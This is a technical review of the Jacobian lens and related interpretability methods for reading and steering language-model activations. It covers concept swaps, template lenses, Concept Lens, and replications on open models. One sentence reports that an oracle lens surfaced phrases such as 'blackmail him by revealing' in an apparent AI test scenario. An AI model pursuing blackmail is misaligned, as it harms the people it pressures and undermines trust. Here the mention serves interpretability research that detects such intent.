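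The final combination is the token part of x, and the rest is the remainder.

For example, let v_spider = (1, 0, 0), v_ant = (0.6, 0.8, 0), v_web = (0.6, 0, 0.8) and x = (3, 0, 1). The dot products with x are 3 for "spider", 2.6 for "web" and 1.8 for "ant", so the method picks "spider" first. With k = 1, the token part is (3, 0, 0), which has 90% of the squared length of x, and the remainder is (0, 0, 1). With k = 2, the method adds "web", lowers the coefficient of "spider" to 2.25, and reproduces x exactly. It never picks "ant", because the dot product of "ant" with x comes entirely from its overlap with "spider". An ordinary J-lens readout, which ranks tokens by dot product, would still give "ant" a fairly high score.

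The split therefore depends on k. A vocabulary has more tokens than a hidden state has entries, and the J-lens vectors typically span the whole space, so a large enough k could fit almost anything and leave no remainder. Gurnee and colleagues call the choice of k somewhat arbitrary and mostly keep it to 25 or less. In the middle layers, beyond about 25 vectors, adding another J-lens vector typically improves the fit to a hidden state less than adding a random vector would. Several of the tokens may describe the same object or scene, as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) points out, so this doesn't mean the model represents 25 separate concepts.

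The list isn't unique either. In the arithmetic problem with 21 as an intermediate result, the fit sometimes gave near misses such as "twent", "26" and "29".

Ostrow and colleagues give a formula that helps explain what ends up in the remainder. A singular value decomposition breaks the averaged Jacobian into input directions b_i, output directions a_i and gains s_i. Each J-lens vector is then

v_t = Σ_i s_i (a_i · w_t) b_i

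Input directions with a small gain barely contribute to any J-lens vector, so they mostly end up in the remainder when the token part uses only a few tokens. A gain can be small because later layers ignore the direction, or because they use it differently in different texts and the effects cancel when averaged. So the remainder could still matter a great deal on a particular prompt.

### Swapping each part

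With k = 16, the token part holds a median of only 6–7% of a concept vector's variance, or squared length. Chance alone could produce a share this large in a small model. The best 16 of 128,000 random directions in 4,096 dimensions (the sizes for Llama 3.1 8B) would together capture about 6% of any given vector's variance, and the share would be smaller in a wider model. The share alone therefore doesn't show that the concept vector has anything to do with tokens, so the evidence has to come from interventions.

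In the naming experiment, the model thinks of an item from a category and then names it in one word. Asked for a sport, Sonnet 4.5 says "Soccer". Gurnee and colleagues tried to swap the model's choice for another item, such as rugby, at every token position. They used the two items' J-lens vectors, the token parts of their concept vectors, and the remainders, always with steps of the same length. A swap succeeded if the new item, which started outside the model's top ten predictions, reached the top five.

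For two-hop questions, they built a vector for each intermediate concept. For example, the vector for China is the mean hidden state over prompts that hint at China in different ways and ask different things about it, minus the mean over all the intermediate concepts. Varying the questions should keep any one answer, such as "Beijing", from dominating the vector. Here k was 25, and the token part typically held 10–15% of the variance. A swap succeeded if the answer that fit the new concept became the top prediction, a stricter criterion than in the naming experiment.

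| Direction used for the swap | Naming an item | Two-hop questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| Token part | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, J-lens coordinates held fixed | 0% | 6% |

On two-hop questions, the token part of an activation-derived vector worked as well as the J-lens vectors. The remainder did much worse, even though it accounted for 85–90% of the variance.

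The naming experiment used equal step lengths. A token part with 6–7% of the squared length is about a quarter as long as the whole vector, so it had to be stretched roughly fourfold. The result therefore shows that the token part is much more effective for its length, but not that it accounts for most of the effect of adding the whole vector. Likewise, in the tool-choice experiments, the component along the target's output row had almost no effect until it was stretched.

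### Holding the coordinates fixed

The remainder still changed 28% of the two-hop answers. It may have acted on the answer directly, or later layers may have detected France in the remainder and written it back into the hidden state along J-lens vectors, which then changed the answer.

To tell these apart, Gurnee and colleagues ran each prompt unedited and recorded the hidden states' coordinates along the J-lens vectors in the concept's token part, plus the vector for the concept's name if the fit had left it out. They then swapped the remainders while resetting those coordinates to the recorded values. Success fell from 28% to 6%. This rules out a strong effect of the remainder on the answer when those coordinates are unchanged.

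But the control also preserves the token part for China, in addition to blocking the one for France, because it resets the coordinates to values recorded in a run where the hidden states represented China. Later layers then receive a remainder for France and a token part for China, and the 6% shows that the token part usually has the stronger effect. The remainder might do better if the coordinates were held at a neutral value, such as their average over many prompts.

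The fall to zero in the naming experiment was almost guaranteed. Near the output, J-lens vectors are nearly the same as output rows, so holding the "Rugby" coordinate fixed at every layer nearly fixes that word's logit.

### How much of the result is built in

The naming experiment is partly circular even without this control, because J-lens vectors are defined by their average effect on token logits and the experiment measures whether the model says a token. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that some link between J-lens readouts and what the model says should hold by construction, and Dehaene and colleagues describe reportability as what the method was built to capture.

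The algebra makes the circularity more specific. Once the fit has converged, the remainder r is at right angles to every J-lens vector on the list, since otherwise changing a coefficient would reduce the error. So for each token t on the list,

v_t · r = 0

Adding r therefore doesn't change the logits of those tokens, to first order and averaged over texts. If the list for rugby includes "Rugby", as it presumably does, a success rate near zero for the remainder roughly follows from its definition.

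The 59% for the token part was less predictable, since the fit could have picked words unrelated to rugby. A second experiment also supports the result. Gurnee and colleagues told the model that someone might have planted a thought in its activations, and asked it to report what it detected. With no injection, its most likely answer was "elephant". When they added the J-lens vector for "lightning" to the hidden states of the user's message, the model reported lightning without having written the word earlier in its reply. The skip path can't explain this, because the report comes at a later position than the injection. Token parts of concept vectors worked nearly as well as J-lens vectors, while remainders produced few reports even at several times the strength.

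Two-hop questions address the circularity better, because the word that has to change isn't the one that defines the vector. But, as with "spider" and "8", the vector for France might already contain part of the answer, "Paris". Neel Nanda (2026) suggests in *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* that the row for "Paris" might be close to the row for "France" plus a general direction for capital cities. The model could then work out in parallel that the answer is something French and that it is a capital, without going through France as a separate step.

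Nanda thinks this is unlikely in Claude, where swapping the intermediate concept takes effect earlier than swapping the answer. But in a replication on Qwen 3.6 27B, swapping the answer worked better than swapping the intermediate concept throughout. Nanda suspects that the questions Qwen could answer were too easy and included many pairs like France and Paris. A successful two-hop swap on such questions may do little more than push the model towards the answer.

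That timing check used J-lens vectors, not the token parts of activation-derived vectors. A list of 25 tokens for France could also include "Paris", so the 61% might include some swaps that inserted the answer. The arithmetic swaps described earlier are harder to explain this way.

### Tasks that don't depend on J-lens directions

If a J-lens vector were the model's only representation of a concept, swapping it would change everything the model does with that concept. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with eight passages whose language was obvious but never named. For a Spanish passage, they swapped the "Spanish" vector for the "French" one and gave the model several tasks.

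| Task | Without the swap | With the swap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Spanish text | Spanish text |
| Say whether the language changes partway (a French sentence was inserted) | Yes | Yes |

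"Spanish" appeared in the J-lens readout about equally often in all these tasks, so a concept appearing there doesn't mean the model uses it for the task. The author and currency questions also involve more than making a word more likely, because the model had to infer an answer from the swapped language.

However, the unchanged continuation is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers made the swap only at the question's tokens, so attention could still reach unedited Spanish text in the passage. The model may never need a summary of which language a text is in to continue it in Spanish. The experiment shows that the continuation doesn't need this summary, but it doesn't test the effect of a swap in the passage itself.

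Line breaks are a more extreme case. When the model continues text wrapped at a fixed width, it puts breaks in about the right places, so its hidden states must contain some measure of line length. Yet almost no number words appeared in the J-lens readout during this task, and swapping every number in the forties for one in the sixties didn't move the breaks. When asked for the line length, the model answered "46", numbers appeared in the readout, and the same swap changed the answer to "65". When the model was asked only for the first letter of the number, the swap changed its answer from "F" to "S". Results were similar across 11 passages.

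The failed swap adds little to the empty readout, because a swap barely changes a hidden state that has almost no component along either vector. The empty readout does show that the model can use a quantity without representing it along the directions for number words. Steering the line breaks would require looking for a direction in the activations.

Gurnee and colleagues also measured what the remainder responds to. They showed the model JavaScript code and told it to imagine that the code was Python. This raised "python" in the J-lens readout by several standard deviations. They took the mean difference in activations between real Python and other code, and removed its 25-token part. The instruction moved the hidden states along this remainder by at most about one standard deviation, while genuine examples of a property moved them by three to six. The pattern was the same for verb tense,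 parts of speech and capital letters. Conversely, a sentence in the past tense moved the hidden states six standard deviations along the remainder for tense, while "past" stayed far down the J-lens ranking.

So the remainder seems to reflect properties of the text, while the token part depends more on what the model has been asked to think about. A direction computed from examples, such as the mean difference in activations between Python and JavaScript files, may therefore mostly capture what Python code looks like and contain little of what the model would use to answer a question about Python.

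A broader test removed the hidden states' components along the ten most active J-lens vectors at each position. Tokens among the model's ten most likely next words were exempt, so that the edit wouldn't simply block the answer. When the widest range of layers was edited, accuracy on two-hop questions fell to near zero, and performance on translation and summarising dropped well below that of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Performance barely fell on sentiment classification, multiple-choice questions and finding an answer in a given text. On mathematics problems, it fell much less when the model could write out its steps. These differences may partly reflect how much damage each task tolerates, since choosing among four options requires less precision than writing a translation.

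### Do the tokens name the concept?

J-lens tokens could still be useful labels for a steering vector, even if most of the vector lies outside the token part. *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion* (De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of finding out what a vector stands for. It uses two kinds of vector at layer 42 of Qwen3.6-27B: mean differences for 334 concepts from the AxBench benchmark, and vectors trained to steer the model towards 119 behaviours.

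Their method trains a copy of the model to write text whose hidden states align with a given direction. They compared it with a natural-language autoencoder, which describes a direction in words, and with a search for the best-matching passages in 10 million tokens of text. For the J-lens, they turned the top ten tokens into a short prose summary. They then had a language model try to pick the right concept from ten candidates using each method's output. The table also shows its accuracy when it was given text that the original model wrote while steered with the vector.

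| What the judge saw | Mean differences | Trained behaviour vectors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text written to match the direction | 95.8% | 83.7% |
| Natural-language autoencoder | 92.8% | 85.7% |
| J-lens summary | 85.3% | 71.4% |
| Passages found by search | 61.4% | 51.3% |
| Output of the steered model | 85.6% | 86.8% |

For mean differences, ten J-lens tokens identified the concept as often as the steered model's own output did, which is good for a method that needs no extra trained model. However, the test is lenient because the tokens only have to fit one candidate better than nine others. For the trained vectors, the J-lens fell 15 percentage points behind the steered output. These vectors clearly changed what the model wrote, but single words described the changes less well. The judge saw eight texts from each of the other methods and only one J-lens summary. This explains little of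 the J-lens's gap to the best method on mean differences, because the judge identified the concept 93.7% of the time from just one of that method's texts.

The direction of a model's assistant persona is harder to label. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) computed this direction at layer 32 of Qwen3-32B, separately for 31 languages. They took the model's mean activations during its default behaviour and subtracted its mean activations when playing other characters. They then used gradient pursuit to fit each direction with J-lens vectors. The first token selected was "recommendations" in 15 languages, "policies" in 11, and "activities", "actions" or "subsidies" in four others.

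These words fit an assistant that gives advice, but few people would guess the persona from them. The next tokens for English included a closing bracket with a colon and a line break. Ranking tokens by dot product gave "assistance" and "support" in many languages, along with vague words such as "areas" and "related". The opposite end of the ranking had Chinese words for "eternal" and "forever" and German erotic vocabulary. The logit lens gave nothing interpretable in any language.

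The first token also gives little indication of how much the directions differ. Their cosine with the English direction ranged from 0.91 for Spanish to 0.38 for Swahili, yet in 30 of the 31 languages the first token was one of the same five nouns. The directions do affect behaviour, since steering towards the assistant persona cut the share of harmful requests that the model usefully helped with from 51% to 23%. Yoo and colleagues steered only with whole directions, so it isn't clear whether the part that decodes to "recommendations" contributed to that drop.

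## Concepts that take more than one token

One reason single tokens describe some steering vectors badly is that many concepts have no token of their own. A model's tokenizer keeps common words whole and splits most others into fragments. In Claude's vocabulary, "photosynthesis" begins with the token "phot" and "blackmail" with "black". W_U has no row for either word, so there is no vector for J_l^T to map back to layer l.

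The first fragment's row is a poor substitute because other words share it, as with the tool names that began with "get". A direction for "black" doesn't distinguish "blackmail" from "black hole". Summing or averaging the fragments' vectors doesn't solve the problem either, because the result is the same for "black hole" and "hole black", as Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) point out in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*. Gurnee and colleagues averaged J-lens scores over a word's tokens, but this didn't help.

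One could define a word's direction as the average gradient of the probability of writing the whole word. For a word made of tokens a and b, that probability is P(a) P(b | a). Computing the second factor requires appending a to the text and running the model again, so each word needs its own runs. The J-lens, by contrast, gets every token's vector from a single set of backward passes.

### The template lens

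Gurnee and colleagues therefore went back to activations. They listed about 12,700 common words and had Claude write short passages for each one, varying the topic and style. Each passage leads up to the word w without containing it and stops just before w would appear. Let μ_w be the mean hidden state at the last token of these passages, μ the mean over all words, and Σ the covariance of the hidden states across all the passages. The template for w at that layer is

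t_w = (Σ + λI)^-1 (μ_w − μ)

where λ is a small number that keeps the inverse stable. The template works like a J-lens vector. Its dot product with a hidden state gives a score for w, and one can add it to the hidden state or swap it for another template.

The inverse covariance makes t_w the linear discriminant rather than an ordinary difference of means. The linear discriminant is a standard statistical method for separating two groups, which here are the texts that lead up to w and all other texts.

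### When the two kinds of direction coincide

Under certain assumptions, a template is an activation-derived estimate of what the J-lens computes from output rows. The argument uses Stein's lemma, a result about Gaussian distributions. Let x be the hidden state and g(x) the probability that the model writes w next. If x is Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ, then

E[∇g(x)] = Σ^-1 E[g(x)(x − μ)]

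The lemma follows from integration by parts. The gradient of a Gaussian density p is −Σ^-1 (x − μ) p, so

E[∇g] = ∫ p ∇g dx = −∫ g ∇p dx = Σ^-1 ∫ g (x − μ) p dx

The left side is the average gradient of the probability of w. For a single-token word, that is close to the J-lens vector. On the right side, each hidden state counts in proportion to the probability of w, which amounts to averaging over texts that lead up to w. If P(w) is the overall frequency of w, the expectation on the right equals P(w)(μ_w − μ), and therefore

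Σ^-1 (μ_w − μ) = E[∇g(x)] / P(w)

So the template and the average gradient point in the same direction. The plain mean difference, which most people use for steering, is Σ times the average gradient. It points in that direction only if the average gradient is an eigenvector of Σ, as it is when hidden states vary equally in all directions.

For example, suppose the first entry of a two-dimensional hidden state records how much the text is about cooking, and the second how strongly the model expects "butter". Only the second affects the probability of "butter", so the gradient is (0, 1). Let the entries have variances 4 and 1 and a covariance of 1, since cooking and butter go together. The mean difference is then proportional to (1, 1), which is as much about cooking as about butter. Multiplying by the inverse covariance gives (0, 1) again. (The causal inner product makes a similar conversion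 at the last layer, using the covariance of the output rows.)

Gurnee and colleagues note that the lemma's assumptions don't hold exactly. Hidden states aren't Gaussian, and the probability of w depends on more than one hidden state, because later layers also attend to other positions. The second failure seems more serious. As in the recipe example for the tuned lens, a later layer may copy "butter" from an earlier line, so the cooking entry predicts the word without causing it. The cause lies outside x, so the inverse covariance can't remove this correlation, and the template keeps a cooking component. The J-lens avoids the problem by differentiating with the rest of the text held fixed.

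The two methods also average different gradients. The J-lens carries back a token's output row and gives every text equal weight. The gradient of a probability is

∇p_w = p_w (∇z_w − Σ_s p_s ∇z_s)

where z_s is the logit of token s and the sum runs over all tokens. It is close to zero wherever w is very unlikely, so the average depends mostly on texts where w is a plausible next word. The J-lens also averages over effects on later positions, while g concerns only what comes next.

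*Template lens*, by the developer ec75hash (2026), compared the two kinds of vector directly in Qwen3.6-27B. For single-token words, the median cosine between template and J-lens vector was 0.115, about eight times what random directions would typically give but far from a match. However, the test used only 12 words and 624 passages, which confines the templates to at most 623 of the model's 5,120 dimensions. If those dimensions are unrelated to the J-lens vectors, no template could have a cosine much above 0.35. The highest cosines for individual words were 0.18–0.33, so the low median is little evidence of how closely templates from a larger set of passages would match the J-lens vectors.

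### Reading and swapping longer words

Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on 126 questions whose intermediate concepts were one to four tokens long. The J-lens usually ranked single-token concepts in its top ten but did much worse as concepts got longer, while the template lens did about equally well at every length. For a question that depended on photosynthesis, the template lens ranked the whole word near the top, while the J-lens's best result was "phot".

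Swaps followed the same pattern on 112 pairs of concepts, 53 single-token and 59 multi-token. When asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* and *The Nutcracker*, the model answered "Russian". Swapping the Tchaikovsky template for the Beethoven template changed this to "German", and the reverse swap worked on a question about Beethoven. Swapping the J-lens vectors for the first fragments, "tch" and "beeth", changed neither answer.

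On single-token concepts, the template lens was slightly worse than the J-lens at reading and somewhat better at swapping. On the 50 two-hop questions from the earlier experiments, it was better at reading and worse at swapping. So two very different calculations gave about equally useful directions, as one would expect if Stein's lemma holds approximately. The directions could still differ considerably.

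In the small Qwen test, ec75hash found a similar effect of length on passages held out from fitting:

| Tokens in the word | Template ranked first | First fragment in J-lens top ten |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100% | 92% |
| 2 | 100% | 67% |
| 3 | 92% | 33% |
| 4 | 92% | 0% |

The columns aren't directly comparable, since a template had only 11 competitors and a J-lens token had about 248,000. But that difference doesn't explain why only the J-lens got so much worse with length.

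For steering, ec75hash added plain mean differences instead of swapping templates. Adding the difference from Tchaikovsky to Beethoven changed the model's answer for the birthplace of *Swan Lake*'s composer from Russia to Germany at some settings. Adding the reverse difference made the model mention *The Nutcracker* but didn't change its answer. The difference from "fire" to "mirror", meant as a control, also disturbed the text. These results fit the formula above, in which a plain mean difference includes whatever tends to accompany the word.

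### Early answers and other faults

The template lens sometimes shows the final answer at early layers, where it should show an intermediate concept. Gurnee and colleagues compare this to the tuned lens, which is also a linear predictor of the model's output and has the same fault. The recipe example suggests that this happens because clues to the answer in a hidden state become part of the answer's template, even if the model hasn't worked out the answer yet.

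Templates are also unreliable at the last layer. When the model's next word was in the template vocabulary, its template ranked in the top ten only 67% of the time. Attention is unlikely to be the main cause, because the next token depends only on the last hidden state. The passages may be part of the cause, since they lead up to w in their writers' judgement, while g is the model's own probability. In a larger set of 175 words, ec75hash found 13 that Qwen rarely ranked in its top 50 at the end of the passages meant to lead up to them, and the templates for these words responded erratically. Keeping only passages where Qwen ranked the intended word highly lowered accuracy, because too few passages were left.

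A few words also appear near the top of the template readout on many unrelated texts. Gurnee and colleagues remove them from the vocabulary. One possible cause is that t_w · h includes the term t_w · μ, which is the same for every text and larger for some words than others. ec75hash corrects for such differences between words by subtracting each word's average score on ordinary text and dividing by the spread of its scores.

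Each template takes a few hundred runs of the model, and someone has to choose the words or phrases in advance. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, a collection of lenses for open models, has templates for 13,731 words and phrases in Qwen3.6-27B, including "ice cream" and "what this means". But nobody could list every phrase a model might represent.

Gurnee and colleagues therefore built an oracle lens, which generates its own phrases. They trained one model to predict a phrase's template from its text, then used reinforcement learning to train a second model, the oracle, to propose phrases whose templates add up to a given hidden state. In one test scenario, the J-lens showed only "black" at the sign-off of an email, while the oracle's phrases included "blackmail him by revealing" and "expose his affair and".

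In Claude Haiku 4.5, the phrases explained an average of 31% of the hidden states' variance after whitening. *Oracle Lens*, a public version for Qwen3.6-27B, explains about 18%, while the phrase combinations it was trained on explain 48%. Since the oracle builds on templates, it may also share their tendency to predict the answer. At most positions its phrases look like continuations of the text, but at full stops and line breaks they are more often comments on the situation.

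### Completing the first fragment

Gong and colleagues treat the J-lens's fragments as clues. Their method, Concept Lens, has two stages:

1. Take likely first tokens from the top 100 of the J-lens readout. Show the model the original prompt and one of these tokens, and let it complete the name of a concept. This gives up to 25 candidates per layer.
2. Put each candidate into a fixed text that asks the model to remember the concept and then states that the capital of France is Paris. Average the hidden states over the sentence about France, after subtracting what is typical at each position. The result is the candidate's vector.

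To score a candidate at another layer, they use the averaged Jacobians to find the vector there that has nearly the same effect on the last hidden state. They then compare this effect with the effect of the hidden state they are reading. The method also works with the R-lens, the variant of the J-lens with a modified backward pass.

A template comes from texts where the model is about to output a word, while a Concept Lens vector comes from a text where the model has just processed one. The Concept Lens vector could therefore simply record the input. To reduce this risk, Gong and colleagues weighted each position in the sentence about France by how well its hidden state matched the J-lens vectors of 300 single-token words.

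They then tested 500 other single-token words, splitting each into two fragments, such as "air" and "port". In 98.0–99.8% of cases, the resulting vector was closer to the correct word's J-lens vector than to any of the other 499. Averaging the two fragments' vectors identified the correct word in only 23–67% of cases. However, a vector can be closest to the correct word's without pointing in nearly the same direction. In a version of the test with the R-lens on three models, the median cosine with the word's output row at the end of the network was only 0.34–0.45.

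The main test used 2,400 questions with intermediate concepts of two to four tokens, on five models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. One question asks for the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. The model has to identify the object as a "black hole" to reach the answer, "event horizon". The table gives averages over the models, and a success at any layer in a broad middle range counts.

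| | With J-lens | With R-lens | Template lens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Concept among the candidates | 44% | 62% | 26% |
| Concept in the top ten | 37% | 54% | 22% |
| In the top ten after adding it to the candidates | 89% | 90% | 74% |

Much of the Concept Lens's advantage over the template lens comes from having the right concept among its candidates. Gong and colleagues gave the template lens 38,400 concepts, which still covered only a quarter of the questions. The comparison in the last row is also uneven, because each template competed with tens of thousands of others, while each Concept Lens candidate competed with at most 25 others besides the single tokens.

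Finding a concept among the candidates is weak evidence that the hidden state contains it, because the model is given the question when it proposes candidates and may solve it again. Given the question but no first token, the models proposed the right concept in 43–71% of cases. The scoring stage does depend on the hidden state. When Gong and colleagues kept the candidates fixed but swapped in the hidden state from a question about a different concept, the share of correct concepts in the top ten fell from 61–87% to 1–10%.

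Concepts that share a first token were harder to tell apart. On 37 pairs of questions about such concepts, Concept Lens picked the right concept for both questions in 19 to 26 pairs, depending on the model, compared with about nine expected from guessing.

Gong and colleagues also used the vectors to swap concepts. They counted a swap as successful if the answer for the new concept entered the model's top ten and the original answer left it. Swaps with the J-lens succeeded in 16–59% of cases, depending on the model. Swaps with templates succeeded in only 1–10%, which is surprising because template swaps had worked in Claude. Step length may explain part of the difference. The experiment took a hidden state from a question about the new concept and made each added step as long as that state's component along the concept's vector. The inverse covariance turns templates towards directions in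 which hidden states vary little, so the template steps may have been short. Consistent with this, the original answer stayed in the top ten in 41–92% of template swaps, compared with 4–32% for Concept Lens.

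## Tests of the Jacobian lens on open models, and theories of why it works

Most of the evidence for the J-lens comes from Claude models, whose weights Anthropic hasn't released. But fitting the lens takes little compute, and other researchers soon tried it on open models. J-lens vectors strongly promote their corresponding words in nearly all of these models. It is much less clear whether they do so better than raw output rows, or whether later layers use them as concepts.

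### Steering in 19 models

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (November 2026) reports the broadest steering test, covering 19 models with 410 million to 14 billion parameters from the Pythia, Qwen3, OLMo-2, Llama-3 and Gemma-3 families. The researchers took the J-lens vectors of 300 words and scaled each to the length of a typical hidden state at the layer where they added it. They added one vector at a time to all but the first 16 positions of a text, then checked whether its word ranked first among 1,500 candidates. At 53% of the model's depth, 92–100% of the words ranked first in 18 of the models. In the other model, Qwen3-8B, 52% ranked first at that depth and 98.7% at 73% of the depth.

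The test has no baseline with raw output rows, so it is weak evidence that the Jacobian corrected for drift. The added vectors were as long as the hidden states and were present at the position where the model predicts the next word. At that strength, the skip path alone might make most words the top prediction, as it seems to have done for raw rows in Zahedi and colleagues' experiments on Gemma.

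Steering towards "dog" should also raise "puppy" more than "carburetor". To first order, adding the vector for word s should change the logit of token t in proportion to v_t · v_s / |v_s|. The researchers compared this prediction with the measured changes in log-probability, after subtracting each vector's average effect and each word's average response. The rank correlation averaged 0.70, against 0.01–0.04 for shuffled words. That is high for a formula that strictly holds only for tiny steps. But "dog" and "puppy" presumably also have similar output rows, so w_t · w_s might predict these side effects nearly as well without any Jacobian.

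The paper does use raw rows to compare how different models arrange their words. For 1,456 words, it computed the cosines between all pairs of word vectors in each model and measured how well these cosines agreed across model families, on a scale where 0 means no relation. Raw rows scored 0.64, while J-lens vectors scored 0.50 at the first layer and 0.78 late in the network. Carrying the rows back therefore increased agreement in late layers but reduced it in the earliest ones, where Gurnee and colleagues had found mostly noise. Even with randomly initialised layers and the trained W_U, the agreement was 0.57, which shows how much of the arrangement comes from W_U and the skip path.

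A test on images avoids the skip path. Qwen3-VL is a language model with an image encoder, and a vector added in the encoder can reach W_U only through later layers. The researchers carried the model's output rows back into the encoder, showed the model two dogs side by side, and added "elephant" minus "dog" to one half of the picture. The model then reported an elephant in that half only. Across 24 such pairs of objects, this worked every time with Qwen3-VL's own vectors and in 92% of cases with vectors from other language models, after a rotation fitted on other words. Steering also changed answers about the object's visual attributes. These answers matched the new object in 74% of cases with steering and 6% without, so the later layers were doing more than repeating a word.

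The paper also allows a comparison between J-lens vectors and activation-derived vectors inside language models. A word's J-lens vector raised its logit by 15.7 relative to those of other class names. The activation-derived vector, which is the mean hidden state after texts ending in the word minus the average over words, raised it by 6.9. Some of this difference is expected because J-lens vectors are chosen to raise logits. The activation-derived vectors may also partly record the input, since the word has just appeared in it.

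### Why the logit lens won on GPT-2

An independent replication on GPT-2 small and medium seemed to be evidence against the J-lens. Its author, a self-described beginner, ran both lenses on 60 prompts and recorded how highly each lens ranked the model's own top next token. The logit lens did better at all 11 layers of GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 layers of GPT-2 medium. The remaining layer was almost a tie, with median ranks of 220 and 221. In GPT-2 small, the J-lens's median rank was in the thousands at early layers, while the logit lens's stayed between 1 and 43.

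This doesn't contradict the original paper, which also found the J-lens worst at predicting the next token. *Silent Alarm* (2026), which uses the lens to look for signs that a model recognises danger, likewise warns against reading the lens's output as a next-token prediction. GPT-2 is also the model for which nostalgebraist developed the logit lens, and it suits that lens unusually well. The replication didn't look for intermediate concepts or try any interventions. Its first fit used only 30 texts, though a second with 150 gave nearly the same result.

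At layer 9 of GPT-2 small, the J-lens gave each of the next five tokens thousands of times less probability than the logit lens did. In GPT-2 medium, the gap was larger for the second to fifth tokens than for the first. This finding is harder to dismiss than the others because the J-lens averages over effects on later positions, so one might expect it to predict the next few tokens well.

A possible reason is that J_l describes how the output *changes* with the hidden state. Predicting the last hidden state itself also requires a constant offset, which the J-lens leaves out. The logit lens leaves it out too, but the resulting error depends on what the matrix does to the average hidden state, which can be far from zero. The first positions in a text are known to have hidden states with very large norms. Leaving them out of the fit improved the J-lens's median rank, averaged over early layers,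 from 8,320 with no positions left out to 1,937 with 16 and 408 with 32, but the logit lens still did better at every layer.

The replication showed that in tests of this kind, a bias in the model's final normalisation can make a lens look more accurate than it is. In GPT-2, this bias adds a fixed amount to each token's logit, and the amount has a correlation of 0.66 with the logarithm of the token's frequency. Removing the bias worsened the logit lens's median rank at the first layer from 43 to 910, and the J-lens's from 2,759 to 40,992. The logit lens still did better, but much of its apparent accuracy at that layer came from favouring common tokens.

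The other lesson is that a lens can win on average rank without reflecting the text, so it's worth checking its top tokens before trusting the score. When the author kept only the largest 1% of the Jacobian's entries, the J-lens began to win at 7 of 11 layers, but its top token was always one of the same nine, all generic filler such as commas and spaces. The remaining entries belonged to two of GPT-2's known outlier dimensions.

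A separate experiment on GPT-2 medium replaced J_l with J_l + λI, which mixes the Jacobian lens with the logit lens. Next-token scores improved steadily as λ grew, but they had to improve eventually because the mixture becomes equivalent to the logit lens when λ is large enough. The only informative result came at layer 12, where the mixture slightly outscored the pure logit lens (0.294 to 0.275), though the samples were small.

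*Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* repeated the test that the J-lens was designed for on Pythia-2.8B, using the original paper's six sets of prompts with known intermediate concepts and a lens fitted on 1,000 texts. The J-lens scored higher than the logit lens and the tuned lens on all six sets, but its lead on associations is meaningless because all three lenses scored below 0.01. On two-hop questions it scored 0.47, against 0.30 and 0.35 respectively, where 1 would mean that the concept always ranked first at some layer. Pythia is older and much smaller than the Claude models, so the J-lens's advantage in reading intermediate concepts is unlikely to be specific to Claude.

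### The review Anthropic asked for

Anthropic asked Neel Nanda for a public review of its paper. Much of the review is an attempt to explain why a lens built from output rows should find intermediate concepts at all.

Nanda's example is the sentence "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". Models look up facts such as "basketball" and "Chicago" at the word "Jordan", before later words show which one is needed. Many names may bring up "basketball", and many later computations may use it, so it is efficient to store the concept along one direction that all of them share. In some texts, the later computation is just saying the word, so the direction that makes the model say "basketball" later should overlap with the direction that stores the concept. When averaged over many texts, the other uses cancel and saying the word remains.

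The argument also implies that the lens will miss some things. If only one part of the network writes a concept and only one part reads it, those parts need not use the shared direction. A concept in the shared space also may not have its own token.

Nanda thinks the J-lens works better than the logit lens mainly because "basketball" is likely to appear later in the sentence but unlikely right after "Jordan". The review supports this with the original paper's ablations, in which a J-lens restricted to the current position did only mildly better than the logit lens.

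Nanda's review also explains why a derivative should work better than a regression like the tuned lens. If the model currently represents basketball, a regression predicts what it will probably have computed from that by the last layer. A derivative describes what happens if the model represents basketball slightly more strongly, and Nanda argues that such a small change can't trigger further computation. That argument is too strong, because a Jacobian from a single text does include the effects of further computation, as in the earlier example of "France" and "Paris", and only averaging removes them.

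Nanda found the swaps in multi-step arithmetic and the planned rhyme convincing, and had no good alternative explanation for them. Nanda was less persuaded by experiments in which the model writes a long text after an edit, because the edit may only make the model say or avoid one word, which then influences the rest of the text.

Nanda also expects J-lens vectors to be noisy, and the noise to do more harm when writing to activations than when reading them. Removing a noisy vector takes out only part of the concept. A stronger edit can compensate, but it also amplifies whatever else the vector contains. The review rates the J-lens as about as useful as sparse autoencoders, good for suggesting hypotheses about a model but less good for confirming them.

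Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia reproduced several of the paper's results on Qwen 3.6 27B, using only 25 texts to fit the lens. They also found that on ambiguous sentences, such as a line that could be prose or verse, the lens showed Chinese tokens meaning "what does it mean", often followed by "poem" or "song". Nothing obvious in the English text made the model likely to write those Chinese words. Steering against their vectors made the model worse at working out the context. The results are preliminary, and steering may simply have damaged the model. If the results hold up, a token's direction can represent something the model is doing, in this case resolving an ambiguity, and the token is only a rough label for it.

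### Averaging as a filter

Nanda's explanation relies on some directions surviving the average while others cancel. Ostrow and colleagues worked out which ones survive. Take a step d of length 1 at layer l, in one text. Let K be the Jacobian from that position to one τ tokens later, so that K d is the change in the last hidden state there. Three quantities describe how the step behaves:

- The magnitude a is the average length of K d over texts and distances τ.
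- The lag coherence ρ_τ compares later positions within a text. Average K d over τ in each text, take the length of the result, average these lengths over texts, and divide by a. The value is 1 if the change is in the same direction at every later position.
- The context coherence ρ_c compares texts. It is the length of the average over all texts and distances, divided by the average length for single texts. It is 1 if every text responds in the same direction.

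When we multiply the three, the denominators cancel, leaving

|J_l d| = a ρ_τ ρ_c

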